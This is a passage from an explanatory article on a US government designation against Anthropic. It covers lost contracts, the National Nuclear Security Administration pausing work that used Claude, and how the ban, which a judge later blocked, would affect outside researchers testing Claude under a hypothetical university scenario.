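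The commercial harm is better documented. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies ended or suspended their use of Claude within days. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about doing business with it. Trade associations reported cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships among their members. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures took full effect.

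The clearest documented interruption of technical work was at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. It told its teams to "pause work" that it funded and that used Anthropic's models. Lin does not say whether any of this work was safety testing. If some was, a government order interrupted it directly, rather than through a chilling effect.

### What outside testers may still do

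Hegseth did not designate anyone who tests Anthropic's models. Unlike the June export order, the designation also does not distinguish between people by nationality.

Suppose the invented team's closed US model is Claude, and the university also has a Pentagon contract to study drone navigation. The team may keep testing Claude through its paid account if it keeps that work separate from the drone contract. If the Pentagon had hired the team to test AI models, the team would probably have to leave Claude out, and the Pentagon would learn less about a model it considers dangerous. It is less clear whether the ban covers research grants, because section 4713 concerns procurement, but a cautious university might apply it to grants as well.

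Hegseth's post would have had a much greater effect. Read literally, it would have barred the university from keeping even a paid Claude account, because the drone contract made the university a military contractor. The post stood for almost four weeks before Lin first blocked it. A university lawyer who told researchers to stop using Claude during those weeks would have been following an order that the government later admitted it had no power to issue.
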